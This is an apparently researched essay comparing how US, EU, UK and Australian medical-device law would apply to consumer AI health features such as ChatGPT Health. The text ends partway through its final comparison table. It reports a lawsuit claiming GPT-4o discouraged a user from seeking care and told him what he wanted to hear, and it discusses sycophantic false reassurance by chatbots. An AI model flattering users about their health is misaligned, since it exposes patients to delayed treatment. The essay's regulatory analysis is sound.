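ChatGPT Health began as a separate space within ChatGPT. Users in the US could connect their medical records through the company b.well, and could add Apple Health and apps such as MyFitnessPal and Weight Watchers. ChatGPT then used this information in its answers. OpenAI suggested using it to understand recent test results, prepare for appointments, get advice on diet and exercise, and compare insurance options. One of its sample questions was "How's my cholesterol trending?" OpenAI said in its announcement that Health would support medical care without replacing it, and was for everyday questions and patterns over time, "not just moments of illness". At first only a small group of early users had access, and the company excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

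On 23 July OpenAI began opening the product to all US adults, including those on the free plan, and stopped keeping it separate from the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI explained that people with early access had held more than 70% of their health conversations outside the dedicated space. ChatGPT can now use connected records in any conversation if the user allows it, for example to take an allergy into account when suggesting a restaurant. The company also said that its model for paying users could help someone consider the factors involved in treatment options a doctor had discussed.

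By autumn, the product did more without a prompt from the user. According to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*, a user can tap a lab result for an explanation without typing a question. ChatGPT can also send an update when new records arrive or when it detects a new trend in Apple Health data. In July, ChatGPT asked permission by default before using health data. Since September, new connections have followed the user's general setting for plugins, which allows "low-risk actions" unless the user changes it. The statement that Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment has not changed.

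Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare on 11 January. Much of it was for health care organisations, but individual subscribers could also connect their health records, lab results and wearable data through Apple Health, Android Health Connect, Function and HealthEx. The law firm Epstein Becker Green compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms at launch and found them similar. Both companies disclaimed liability for the accuracy of health answers and said their products were not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Most of the legal analysis of ChatGPT Health therefore applies to Claude's health connections too.

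### Reference information

A company's safest position is that its software is not a device. FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) puts software for general patient education in this category, even when it selects information to suit the patient. Its examples include helping patients think of questions for their doctor and providing information about gluten-free restaurants, which closely resemble two uses OpenAI advertises.

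The policy is harder to apply to lab results. It also exempts software that displays test results with general background information, unless the maker intends it to interpret or analyse them. ChatGPT is giving background if it tells a user that LDL is the kind of cholesterol that builds up in arteries, but it is interpreting her results if it adds that her LDL has risen by a fifth since last year, possibly because she stopped taking her statin. OpenAI offers help with understanding what a result means and how it has changed, which sounds like interpretation.

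If the function lost this exemption, OpenAI could no longer argue that it is on the FDA's list of things that are not devices. Whether it is a device would still depend on OpenAI's intent.

OpenAI could argue that ordinary ChatGPT is exempt because the policy also exempts general-purpose products, such as note-taking or messaging software. The argument is weaker for a feature that is named Health and imports medical records.

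### The general wellness guidance

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) covers low-risk products that their makers intend only for general wellness. The agency does not intend to examine such products even to determine whether they are devices.

A wellness claim can take two forms. The first concerns weight, fitness, sleep, stress or a similar aspect of general health and mentions no disease. The second links a healthy habit to a chronic disease. The link must be generally accepted, and the claim can say only that the habit "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease or "may help living well with" it. An app can therefore say that good sleep may help people live well with type 2 diabetes, but it cannot claim to treat an anxiety disorder.

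The risk condition was written with physical products in mind. A product is not low risk if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses a technology, such as a laser, that may endanger people without specific regulatory controls. The FDA also advises makers to consider whether it actively regulates similar products. The guidance does not discuss whether wrong advice from a chatbot could count as a risk of this kind.

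The January revision added a policy on products that estimate body measurements, such as blood pressure or blood glucose, with non-invasive sensors. The FDA may treat them as wellness products if the maker intends the readings solely for wellness and the product meets these conditions:

- It is non-invasive and not implanted.
- It does not involve a technology that may endanger people without specific regulatory controls.
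- The maker does not intend it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease.
- The maker does not intend it to replace a device that the FDA has authorised.
- It does not prompt or guide specific clinical action, whether through its claims, its functions or its output.
- If it shows values that mimic clinical ones, someone has validated them.

A product can lose wellness status because of its interface or functionality as well as its advertising. Disqualifying features include treatment guidance, claims of clinical accuracy, and references to specific diseases or diagnostic thresholds. Read literally, the restriction on references to specific diseases would rule out the disease-related claims that the guidance allows elsewhere, so the FDA probably had in mind products that measure the body.

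A wellness product may tell users that it could help to see a health professional when a reading is out of range, but it must not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or give a clinical threshold. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) object in a law firm blog post, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, that people will be confused if a product tells them to seek advice without telling them why. This restriction is especially hard for a chatbot to meet, because the user can ask why, and an honest answer would probably violate it.

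ChatGPT Health's workout and sleep suggestions fit this guidance well, but its explanations of medical records do not, because explaining a diagnosis almost always requires naming the disease.

### Enforcement discretion for patient software

The third route is enforcement discretion. In its 2022 policy, which FDA still listed as final in September 2026, the agency says it generally takes this approach to software that helps patients manage a disease without suggesting specific treatment. Besides the symptom checklists and herb-and-drug tool described earlier, the examples include:

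- coaching people with diabetes or high blood pressure on diet and exercise
- showing trends in vital signs
- giving preventive recommendations from established authorities, based on the user's age, sex and risk factors
- reporting drug interactions, based on the user's diagnosis and current medications.

The last example is surprisingly generous. If the woman who takes sertraline has connected her records, ChatGPT can read the prescription and warn her about interactions with other drugs, much as the FDA describes.

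The discretion does not cover specific diagnoses or treatment recommendations for an individual patient. The FDA also regulates software that assesses the risk of a skin lesion from an image or alerts users when their blood glucose readings leave a set range.

A symptom checklist falls within enforcement discretion partly because it is crude, giving everyone who ticks the same boxes the same list of conditions. ChatGPT Health can combine the symptoms with several years of lab results and doctors' notes. These records make the product more useful, but the better it uses them, the more its answer resembles a diagnosis of that particular patient, and the harder it is to fit the product within enforcement discretion.

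The product will answer questions about whether a particular patient should take a particular drug, as Wachter, a physician, shows in *ChatGPT Health*. He imported his own records in July 2026 and asked whether he was on the best dose of Lipitor, a cholesterol drug. The answer drew on his past results, his doctors' notes and guidelines published that month. He then asked whether he should take daily aspirin after a brief neurological event, given that he had once had bleeding around the brain and had a slightly low platelet count. The answer took these facts into account and was much the same as the conclusion two expert physicians had reached. Two questions from a doctor are not a safety test, and Wachter discloses that OpenAI may support a documentary he is pitching.

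The product's main features compare with the three routes as follows:

| Feature | Best available route | What could take it outside |
|---|---|---|
| Questions for an appointment | Patient education, not a device | Adding a likely diagnosis |
| Workout and meal suggestions | General wellness | Advice meant to treat a disease |
| Updates on trends in Apple Health data | General wellness, or discretion for trends in vital signs | Calling a trend abnormal or naming a disease (wellness route) |
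| Explaining a lab result | Reference information | Interpreting the result |
| Possible causes of symptoms | Discretion for symptom checklists | A specific diagnosis based on the user's records |
| Whether to change a drug or dose | None of the three | Already outside, if OpenAI intends this use |

The last row depends on what OpenAI intends, and OpenAI says it does not intend treatment.

### How the FDA proves intent

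Section 801.4 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations governs how intent is proved. The test is objective intent, so the FDA does not have to accept what a company says about itself. FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* quotes the current wording, which lists three kinds of evidence: the company's expressions, the product's design or composition, and the circumstances of its distribution. Expressions include labelling, advertising and spoken statements. The FDA may also consider that a company knows people use its product for a purpose it does not advertise.

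In August 2021, the FDA amended the rule so that it no longer concludes that a company intends a new use for its device "based solely on" the company's knowledge that health care providers use the device in an unapproved way. Ropes & Gray (2021), a law firm, explains that such off-label use is generally legal and sometimes the standard of care, so manufacturers had long argued that they should not be exposed to prosecution merely for knowing about it. Minsk (2021) points out that the word "solely" still allows the FDA to use this knowledge together with other evidence.

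The limit does not literally cover ChatGPT Health. It protects makers of devices that the FDA has authorised or exempted from premarket notification, and it concerns use by health care providers (eCFR, 2021). OpenAI says its product is not a device, and its users are consumers. OpenAI could still argue that the same principle should apply, since the FDA had said in some earlier cases that knowledge alone was not enough.

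The 2021 amendment also helped companies by removing a sentence that required manufacturers to provide adequate labelling for any other use of their device that they knew about. The FDA's 2022 policy still quotes the older text in a footnote.

### Can a disclaimer outweigh the design?

In the Petrie-Flom Center article *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that OpenAI's disclaimer should not settle whether ChatGPT Health is a medical device. They point out that OpenAI knows people ask ChatGPT about their health, and that some will inevitably use ChatGPT Health to avoid the time and cost of seeing a doctor about, say, a lingering cough. If OpenAI does not build in guardrails against this, they argue, the omission is a deliberate design choice and therefore evidence of intent.

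Foreseeable use is not the same as intended use. If it were, search engines would be medical devices too. The intended-use rule lets the FDA consider what a company knows about how people use its product, but a use is not intended just because the company could have prevented it.

For ChatGPT Health, what OpenAI chose to build and say is better evidence than missing guardrails. It built connections to medical records and a button that explains lab results. At the launch, its head of applications, Fidji Simo, told reporters that ChatGPT "can put every question in the context of your entire medical history", as Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* reports. Search engine makers usually don't build or say anything comparable. OpenAI can reply that all this serves the product's stated purpose of helping people understand their care and talk to their doctors. That is plausible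 for appointment questions and visit notes, but less so for an answer about whether to take aspirin.

Treating safety training as proof of medical intent would give companies a reason to do less of it. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to recognise when someone may need urgent care, and a regulator could call that triage, which is a medical function. Refusing every personal medical question would be the surest way to make the disclaimer true, but it would also remove much of what users find helpful.

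### The WHOOP letter and what happened to it

The FDA dealt with a similar dispute over a disclaimer in 2025. WHOOP, which makes fitness bands, had added a feature called Blood Pressure Insights that gave users a daily estimate of their blood pressure. WHOOP told the FDA that it did not intend the feature to diagnose or treat disease, and that the feature fell under the legal exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software.

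FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025), dated 14 July, rejected both arguments. It held that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the company says. The FDA pointed to the design, which showed the reading on a green, yellow and orange gauge, and to WHOOP's statements, including a promise of "medical-grade" insights. The agency added that it had cleared other blood pressure products whose labelling also did not mention diagnosing hypertension.

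The FDA said in its letter that WHOOP's disclaimers did not outweigh the design. It cited people who were using the feature to monitor their hypertension as evidence that the disclaimers did not work. The agency used this consumer behavior only to support a case it had already made from the product itself.

The FDA also decided that the feature was not low risk. A falsely low reading could give someone with hypertension "inappropriate reassurance" and delay treatment, which could lead to a stroke or heart attack. A chatbot can cause the same kind of harm, because it comes from wrong information rather than a physical hazard such as a laser or needle.

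WHOOP refused to disable the feature, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025). Less than five months later, the FDA issued the revised wellness guidance, which lists blood pressure among the measurements a wellness product may estimate. In one of the guidance's examples, a wrist-worn product that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure qualifies as long as the blood pressure values are validated.

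Lawyers disagreed about what the new guidance meant for the FDA's position on WHOOP. Gonzalez and Newberger wrote that it "guts" the warning letter, and that the FDA had invented the idea of inherent association. DLA Piper noted in *FDA updates its Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidances* (2026) that blood pressure monitors remained on the list of regulated products, and concluded that the agency did not appear to be conceding its position.

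The FDA ended the dispute on 17 June 2026. Its *Closeout Letter* (2026) says the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for the feature, citing both the new guidance and WHOOP's changes to the product and its labelling. The letter does not describe those changes, and it applies only to the modified product. It does not withdraw the FDA's 2025 reasoning or say that the feature is not a device. Gonzalez and Newberger were mostly right about the outcome, but WHOOP had to change its product to get it.

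The 2025 reasoning would have been a real threat to ChatGPT Health. HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months, is used mainly to diagnose and monitor diabetes, so explaining a user's result is at least as closely tied to disease as estimating her blood pressure. OpenAI could reply that WHOOP produced a new measurement, whereas ChatGPT explains one that a laboratory has already made and that her doctor can see.

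The inherent association argument is much weaker now that the FDA accepts blood pressure estimates as wellness features. But the agency can still weigh a product's design against its disclaimer, because Section 801.4 has not changed since the letter and the new guidance counts functionality and user interface as evidence of intended use. The guidance also does not give OpenAI the protection it gave WHOOP. It still excludes advice about treatment, so a chatbot that discusses drug doses is further from a wellness product than a fitness band that shows a blood pressure range.

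### The FDA's attitude to chatbots

The FDA's leaders have shown little interest in using these powers against chatbots. By the time ChatGPT Health launched, Commissioner Marty Makary had called ChatGPT a product to promote, while cautioning about major safety concerns. Gonzalez and Newberger quote a video about the January guidance in which he said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Neither of the two documents issued that day mentions AI by name.

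Martin and Peile write that the FDA leaves health chatbots unregulated. The agency does not appear to have acted publicly against any general-purpose assistant over its health answers, although it may have raised questions in private. It met WHOOP twice before sending the warning letter.

As a result, OpenAI does not have to show the FDA any evidence about ChatGPT Health as long as the agency accepts or tolerates its position. The wellness guidance says being covered by the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective. The only testing it asks for is validation of measured values, which would not reveal a chatbot that reads a correct value and then wrongly reassures the user. OpenAI says physicians tested the product extensively before the July release, but this was again the company's own testing. Outside researchers have since tested ChatGPT Health's triage advice, and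 a later section covers their work.

The courts may take up the question before the FDA does. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI over conversations with GPT-4o, an older model. According to Wachter, Winters had discussed groin pain, thigh numbness and dizziness with it for more than a year. It sometimes told him to get medical help and sometimes discouraged him, and it advised him to spend much of his time reclining. In July 2025 he nearly died of a blood clot in the lungs. Winters blames the advice to rest, which Wachter finds clinically dubious for someone who could still walk. Wachter sees the case more as a model telling an emotionally invested man what he wanted to hear than as a misdiagnosis.

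Winters wants the court to pause OpenAI's consumer health products until independent auditors find them safe. Wachter agrees that such tools need some form of regulation, but he doubts that it is feasible or desirable for the FDA to certify every one. He would assess them more like doctors seeking a licence, by looking at their training and testing them on simulated cases.

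## The same assistant under European, British and Australian rules

In January 2026 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT Health would stay unavailable in the UK and the EU until the company had completed additional compliance measures (Pye, *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK*, 2026). Ordinary ChatGPT remained available there, and people could still ask it about their health.

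This section compares how the rules apply to a hypothetical general-purpose assistant with a health tab. Users can connect their medical records, and the tab explains blood test results, warns about interactions with prescribed drugs and suggests possible causes of symptoms. The maker says, as OpenAI does, that it does not intend the tab for diagnosis or treatment. The woman who takes sertraline could be using it in France, Britain or Australia.

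### Intended purpose in EU law

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation (MDR) also defines a medical device by what its manufacturer intends. Under Article 2, software qualifies if the manufacturer intends it for a specific medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. The article defines intended purpose as the use described in the manufacturer's label, instructions, promotional or sales materials and statements, and clinical evaluation.

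As written, this is narrower than the US test, which also lets the FDA consider a product's design. The European list covers only what the manufacturer has written or said. But it includes sales material, so a disclaimer in the terms of use does not cancel an advertisement. If the maker of the health tab ran an advertisement in which a user finds out why she has been so tired, a regulator could use it as evidence of a diagnostic purpose.

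Recital 19, part of the MDR's explanatory preamble, excludes two kinds of software from its definition of a medical device: general-purpose software, even when people use it in a healthcare setting, and software intended for lifestyle and well-being. A chatbot without the health tab fits the recital well. The tab is a harder case because its maker built it for health questions.

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice are relevant to the tab, both made under an earlier directive with a similar definition of a medical device. *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012) concerned equipment that recorded electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. A competitor wanted to stop its sale because it was not certified as a medical device, and the seller replied that it did not intend the equipment for medical use. The Court held that such equipment is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends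 it for a medical purpose, and this ruling helps the chatbot's maker.

*Snitem* (2017), a case about software that helps doctors prescribe, helps it much less. The Court held that a function that uses a patient's own data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device, even though it does not act directly on the body.

The interaction warning is therefore probably the hardest part of the tab to keep outside the MDR. If the tab reads the woman's sertraline prescription and warns her about St John's wort, it does much the same as the software in *Snitem*, though for a patient instead of a doctor. The FDA's enforcement discretion covers such warnings, but the EU has no equivalent general policy, so the same warning could need full device certification in the EU but no review in the US.

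The main guidance on these questions is MDCG 2019-11, from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which consists of representatives from the member states' authorities. The group revised it in June 2025. The guidance is not binding, but companies and the bodies that certify devices rely on it. Its criteria include whether the software does more than store, transmit or simply search data, whether it does so for the benefit of individual patients, and whether its purpose is one of those in the MDR's definition.

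Unlike a general explanation of LDL cholesterol, an explanation of why this woman's LDL has risen is about an individual patient, and composing it takes more than a simple search of her records. The remaining question is purpose, and the maker will say that it wants to help users understand their results, not to diagnose anything. The guidance also allows a company to divide software into modules and certify only those with a medical purpose. Like the similar US approach to functions, this is difficult to apply when one model answers everything in one text box.

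Article 7 of the MDR prohibits misleading claims about a device's intended purpose, safety or performance. A manufacturer may not claim functions the device lacks, give a false impression about diagnosis or treatment, or suggest uses outside the certified purpose. This would stop the maker from certifying the tab as a drug-interaction checker and then advertising it as a family doctor. But Article 7 applies only to devices, so an authority has to establish that the tab is a device before using the article against the maker.

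### Rule 11 and the class of the health tab

The MDR has four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Rule 11 of its Annex VIII sets the class of most software:

- Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa.
- It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery.
- It moves to class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration.
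- Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa, or IIb if it monitors vital signs whose variation could put the patient in immediate danger.
- All other software is in class I.

If the tab is a device because it informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, it is in class IIa or higher. The coordination group's guidance helps determine the exact class, based on how much the information influences the decision and how serious the patient's situation is. Software that only informs the management of a minor condition is in class IIa, while software that diagnoses a critical condition is in class III.

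A narrow product, such as a checker for interactions with hay fever tablets, would probably stay in IIa. The symptom function is much harder to classify, because users can enter anything from a blocked nose to crushing chest pain. The MDR applies the strictest rule that fits a device's intended purpose, so there would be a strong case for putting a function meant for any symptom in class III. The maker could limit the intended purpose to minor complaints, but the function would still need a way to handle reports of chest pain.

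### What certification would involve

Manufacturers generally certify class I devices themselves. A notified body must assess devices in class IIa and above. This is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated for the task. It audits the manufacturer's quality management system and examines the technical documentation, including the clinical evaluation. It may examine the documentation for only a sample of class IIa and IIb devices, but examines it for every class III device.

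A clinical evaluation is the manufacturer's continuing assessment of the clinical data on its device. A separate guidance document for software divides the evidence into three parts. For the interaction warning, the maker would need to show that St John's wort and sertraline interact, that the software reliably produces the warning when it receives the relevant data, and that the warning is clinically useful to the intended users. The literature already covers the interaction, so the maker would mostly need evidence about the software.

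Two of the MDR's general requirements would be especially hard for a language model to meet. Software must be designed for repeatability and reliability in line with its intended use, but a model may answer the same question differently on different days. Devices for lay people must also perform properly given those people's skills and the variation reasonably expected in how they use the device. A notified body that took this second requirement seriously could ask the maker to observe ordinary users having whole conversations with the tab. Such a study might well reveal false reassurance that exam questions miss. But the MDR does not mention sycophancy or specify a test for it, so much would depend on the reviewer.

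Ong and colleagues point out that long written answers need human evaluators, which makes monitoring after release difficult to automate. They also list the effect of changing the underlying model as unknown. Under the MDR, the manufacturer has to collect data on its device after sale, report serious incidents, and get its notified body's agreement to substantial changes. A manufacturer that replaces its assistant's model several times a year would need either fast reviews or an agreed way of deciding which changes count as substantial.

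### Risk management for a product that can do almost anything

A device manufacturer also has to run a risk management process, and this is where open-ended capability causes the most trouble. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Daria Onitiu, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, 2025) describes the MDR's process as "forward-walking". The manufacturer begins by defining the intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, and every later step depends on that definition. It then lists hazards, estimates the likelihood and severity of harm, reduces the risks, and monitors those that remain once the product is on the market.

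One paper gives the example of a language model that helps GPs decide whom to refer for suspected lung cancer. The maker specifies patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms and excludes emergency care. One GP asks the model to examine an X-ray for signs of cancer, as the maker intended. Another asks it to rule out a lung abscess, and the model does so. The tool is now helping to assess other lung diseases, although the company never decided that it should and nobody estimated the risks.

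Onitiu and colleagues also object that fine-tuning involves trade-offs that manufacturers cannot derive from the intended use, and that manufacturers can judge some risks, such as invented content, only at scale and after release. They want manufacturers to start instead with who will use the model, what it can be made to do and what could go wrong, and work back from there to an intended use they can defend.

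That argument concerns models that developers have specialised for medicine. A general assistant makes the problem worse, because people can be expected to ask it almost anything they would ask a doctor. Still, the MDR's concept of foreseeable misuse would be valuable here. The maker of a certified health tab would have to plan for users who seek a diagnosis, even if it says the tab isn't intended to give one, and show that it had reduced the risk as far as possible. The maker of an uncertified tab has no such duty under the MDR.

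### The link to the AI Act, and two attempts to loosen the rules

The device class also matters under the EU's AI Act of 2024. Article 6 classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by certain other EU laws, such as the MDR, and needs third-party assessment under them. An AI device in class IIa or above is therefore generally high-risk, but one that its manufacturer can certify alone is not high-risk under this rule.

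High-risk status brings duties on data quality, record keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Some of these overlap with the MDR, but the data duties go further and would be difficult to meet for a company that built its health tab on another company's foundation model. The AI Act also has rules for the makers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk", but these rules do not require evidence that a model's health answers are safe for patients. Ong and colleagues conclude that the status of a general model without a clear medical purpose is unclear under the MDR, while a downstream application with a medical purpose is a device.

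The European Commission has proposed changes to both laws. In November 2025 it proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply to products such as medical devices from August 2027. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed in May 2026 to move the date for these products to 2 August 2028.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of the MDR. It would rewrite Rule 11 so that more low-risk software could stay in class I, where no notified body is involved. It would also move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act's list of product laws, so that most of the high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly. The Commission could later add equivalent requirements through device law. The Parliament and the member states must approve the revision, and the current Rule 11 applies until they adopt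 a new one.

The change to Rule 11 could affect the health tab more than the delay does. A tab that explains cholesterol results might drop from class IIa to class I, and its maker could then sell it without outside review of its evidence. The symptom function would probably stay in a higher class because it can involve serious conditions.

### Britain: the claim decides, up to a point

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) took an early position on chatbots in a short 2023 blog post, *Large Language Models and software as a medical device*. The agency wrote that a model is unlikely to be a medical device if it is directed only at general purposes and its developers make no medical claims for it. A model is likely to be a device if someone has developed, adapted or directed it towards specifically medical purposes, or if its developers claim a medical use for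 it.

The agency added that language models were not exempt from device law, though compliance might be difficult. It gave the example of a company that builds a device on somebody else's open model and may not have the development records that software standards require.

Without its health tab, the assistant is therefore probably not a medical device in Britain. The tab's status is less certain, because connecting a model to medical records seems to direct it towards health, though perhaps not towards a "specifically medical" purpose. Ong and colleagues note that British regulators usually consider decision support software a device when it applies automated reasoning, even a simple calculation.

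If the tab is a device, its class may be lower in Great Britain than in the EU. Great Britain still applies regulations from 2002, which are based on older EU directives and have no equivalent of Rule 11. Much software falls in class I unless it allows "direct diagnosis". *Information on how AI is used in Health* (2025), an MHRA background paper, explains that manufacturers of low-risk devices declare their own conformity, while independent Approved Bodies assess medium- and high-risk ones. Northern Ireland follows the EU rules, so the tab could be in class I in Leeds and class IIa in Belfast.

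The meaning of direct diagnosis is unsettled. The MHRA explored it in February 2026 at a workshop for its AI Airlock, a programme in which companies test regulatory questions with the agency. According to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, software allows direct diagnosis if it diagnoses a condition independently or provides the decisive information. For software that lay people use, an indicative diagnosis may be enough. So if the woman in Leeds reports feeling shaky and sweaty and the tab suggests serotonin syndrome, that suggestion could take the tab out of class I.

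The workshop participants, from industry, the NHS, universities and regulators, used a different test for whether a product is a device at all. They thought that a model that tells a user "You have this disease" is probably a device, but that "You may have this disease" leaves the decision to the user. A developer could easily get around this test by training a model to hedge, and a worried user may not notice much difference. The group also found no clear answer on whether telling someone that she is anaemic differs from telling her that her iron is low.

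One of the cases closely resembled the health tab. Numan, an online healthcare provider, positions its AI health coach, Nu, as a wellness tool. It planned to add personalised explanations of blood tests. The participants felt Nu would approach the boundary once it interpreted an individual's medical data to manage, diagnose or treat a condition, or was claimed to do so. On that view, the health tab's explanations of blood tests are also near the boundary, even if its maker never uses the word "diagnosis".

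The participants thought simple disclaimers were not enough and wanted technical guardrails. But they noted that if regulated products refuse questions outside their approved purpose, users can turn to general assistants that answer them. They recommended that unregulated models stop giving medical advice altogether. The report is explicitly not MHRA policy, and the agency has not adopted that recommendation. Ed Middleton, the agency's director of strategy, took a milder position in Digital Health's *One in four UK patients using AI and social media*, saying that chatbots can help with general information but should not replace advice from a professional.

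The MHRA's requirements are clearer in its July 2026 guidance on AI scribes, which record and summarise consultations. *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)*, by the law firm Bristows, describes two scribes with identical functions. One is not a medical device because its maker says it summarises the conversation for the clinician to check, while the other is a device because its maker claims it guides diagnosis and improves outcomes.

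The Royal College of Physicians objected that similar technologies could face different rules because of how companies market them rather than how they work in practice. This is a fair description of the result, and any law based on intended purpose will tend to produce it, in Britain or elsewhere.

Under the guidance, a disclaimer does not limit the intended purpose if it contradicts what the maker claims or implies elsewhere. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology enabled products* calls warnings the lowest level of risk reduction and tells manufacturers to address foreseeable misuse through design first. Bristows points out that the MHRA has no jurisdiction over software that is not a device, so it is unclear how the agency could enforce this against such products. The MHRA might treat a failure to restrict a product's functions as an implied medical claim. If it extended that reasoning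 to general assistants, very few would fall outside device law, but there is no sign that it intends to.

### The National Commission's recommendations

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on new rules. The Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published its recommendations a year later. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes the main ones:

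- The MHRA should authorise new AI models in stages, beginning with close supervision and tight guardrails, like a learner driver's L-plates.
- Monitoring should continue throughout a device's working life.
- The public should be able to look up safety information about particular AI devices, including adverse incidents.
- The MHRA should have stronger enforcement powers.

The UK government accepted all 44 recommendations, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026, last updated 6 October). At the same time, the MHRA opened applications for a third phase of the AI Airlock, which covers monitoring devices after sale.

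Staged authorisation would suit the health tab better than the present system. A maker could begin with a few thousand users and only the interaction warning, then add the symptom function if the first results were good. Monitoring might also detect problems that develop slowly, such as a model that agrees with users more often after an update. But the scheme would not cover a product whose maker successfully argues that it is not a medical device. The background paper for the Commission cited a survey in which just under one in ten people said chatbots were their most-used source of health and care information. Many of them were presumably using products outside the device rules.

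For such products, the Airlock participants suggested light oversight of wellness tools that affect people's health, without the full quality system that device law requires. They also suggested a voluntary "Disqualification Statement", in which a maker would publish its reasons for thinking that its product is not a device and explain how it prevents the product from becoming one. A statement for the health tab would be informative, because the maker would have to explain why interpreting a blood test has no medical purpose.

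### Australia

In Australia, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) applies a similar test. The Therapeutic Goods Act 1989 defines a device by the purpose its supplier intends, judged from the label, instructions, advertising and technical documentation. The TGA's guidance on AI treats language models like any other software. The rules don't cover a general model with no medical purpose, but a company that builds a model into a product with a medical purpose for Australian patients is the manufacturer of a device, even if another company trained the model.

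If the tab is a device, the woman in Brisbane would be using it under the strictest classification outside the EU. Since 2021, Australian rules have distinguished between software that informs a health professional and software that gives a diagnosis or recommends treatment directly to a patient. The same function is usually one class higher when a patient receives the result. A patient-facing diagnostic function starts in class IIa and rises to IIb for a serious disease and class III for one that could kill or severely harm the patient without urgent treatment. The Australian classes therefore explicitly account for the absence of a trained reader, which in the United States mainly determines whether the decision support exclusion applies.

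Australia also excludes some consumer software from device regulation altogether, including many wellness products and some tools for managing an existing condition that is not serious. Explaining a healthy diet would fall under these exclusions, but suggesting that sweating and tremor point to serotonin syndrome would not.

The TGA's enforcement on language models has focused on AI scribes. In 2025 the agency warned that a scribe is a medical device if it suggests diagnoses or treatments the clinician did not mention, and that the supplier must then enter it in the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods before selling it. The agency does not appear to have acted publicly against a general-purpose assistant over its health answers. OpenAI did not exclude Australia when it launched ChatGPT Health, which suggests the company saw less of an obstacle there than in the places it did exclude,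 although Australia's device classes are close to Europe's.

### Should general models that give medical advice count as devices?

Oscar Freyer and Stephen Gilbert, who study device regulation at the Dresden University of Technology, think regulators should apply existing law much more firmly. Gilbert, Harvey and colleagues argued in *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices* (2023) that chatbots for patient care already fall under device law and are too unreliable to be approved. Freyer, Gilbert and colleagues added in *A future role for health applications of large language models depends on regulators enforcing safety standards* (2024) that such products were on the market anyway. They want regulators to enforce the current rules now while developing better ones. They warn that harm to the public will force regulators to act later if they hold back because the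 suppliers are large technology companies.

The argument is that a chatbot that takes someone's symptoms, names likely diseases and recommends treatment performs the tasks the MDR was written to control, and that a disclaimer does not make its advice safer. Ong and colleagues, including Freyer and Gilbert, write that developers continue to release unapproved public applications that meet the EU and US criteria for a medical device.

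An app that presents its chatbot as a doctor claims a medical purpose, so both the EU and British rules clearly cover it. One app on Google Play in 2024 offered an "AI Doctor" built on GPT-4. When a tester described chest pain, breathlessness and nausea after a long flight, it suggested jet lag and did not mention a blood clot in the lungs.

The legal case for treating ChatGPT or Claude as a medical device is weaker without a health feature. The MDR test depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose, Recital 19 excludes general-purpose software, and *Brain Products* confirms that being able to do a medical task is not enough. Lawmakers would probably have to change the definition to cover every capable model. Under the current definition, regulators could still extend coverage somewhat by giving more weight to marketing and to features such as connections to health records. They would have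 the best chance of success with the health tab.

There is also a practical objection to classifying these models as devices. If Gilbert and colleagues are right that the models cannot be approved, this would in effect bar them from answering health questions. Approval may be more achievable now, because current models are far better than those of 2023, but the developer of a general assistant would still have to define an intended purpose that covers nearly all of medicine. In the meantime, people could not ask an assistant to explain a blood test late at night, and some would turn to a worse source. Freyer and colleagues partly meet this objection by suggesting that regulators could choose not to enforce the rules on low-risk applications, as the FDA does.

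Enforcement would also be uneven. A regulator can write to OpenAI, but it can do little about an open model that someone runs on a laptop. A rule aimed at the health feature may also change little. OpenAI kept ChatGPT Health out of Europe, so the woman in Lyon could not connect her records in January 2026. She could still paste her prescription and blood results into ordinary ChatGPT, which nobody had to certify, and ask the same questions. The European rules had delayed the product that a regulator could most easily have inspected.

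That is a reason to look at the general assistant as well as its health tab, as Freyer and Gilbert want, but it does not settle whether device law is the right way to regulate them. The table compares how the four systems treat a function that advises patients directly. The class and evidence columns apply only if the function counts as a device.

| Regulator | Who decides intent | Default class | Evidence before sale |
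|---|---|---|---|
| FDA (United States) | The maker first; the FDA can look past its statements to design and distribution | No single class for software; a new type with no predicate starts in Class III unless the FDA grants a De Novo request | Substantial equivalence for a 510(k); evidence of safety and effectiveness for De Novo or premarket approval |
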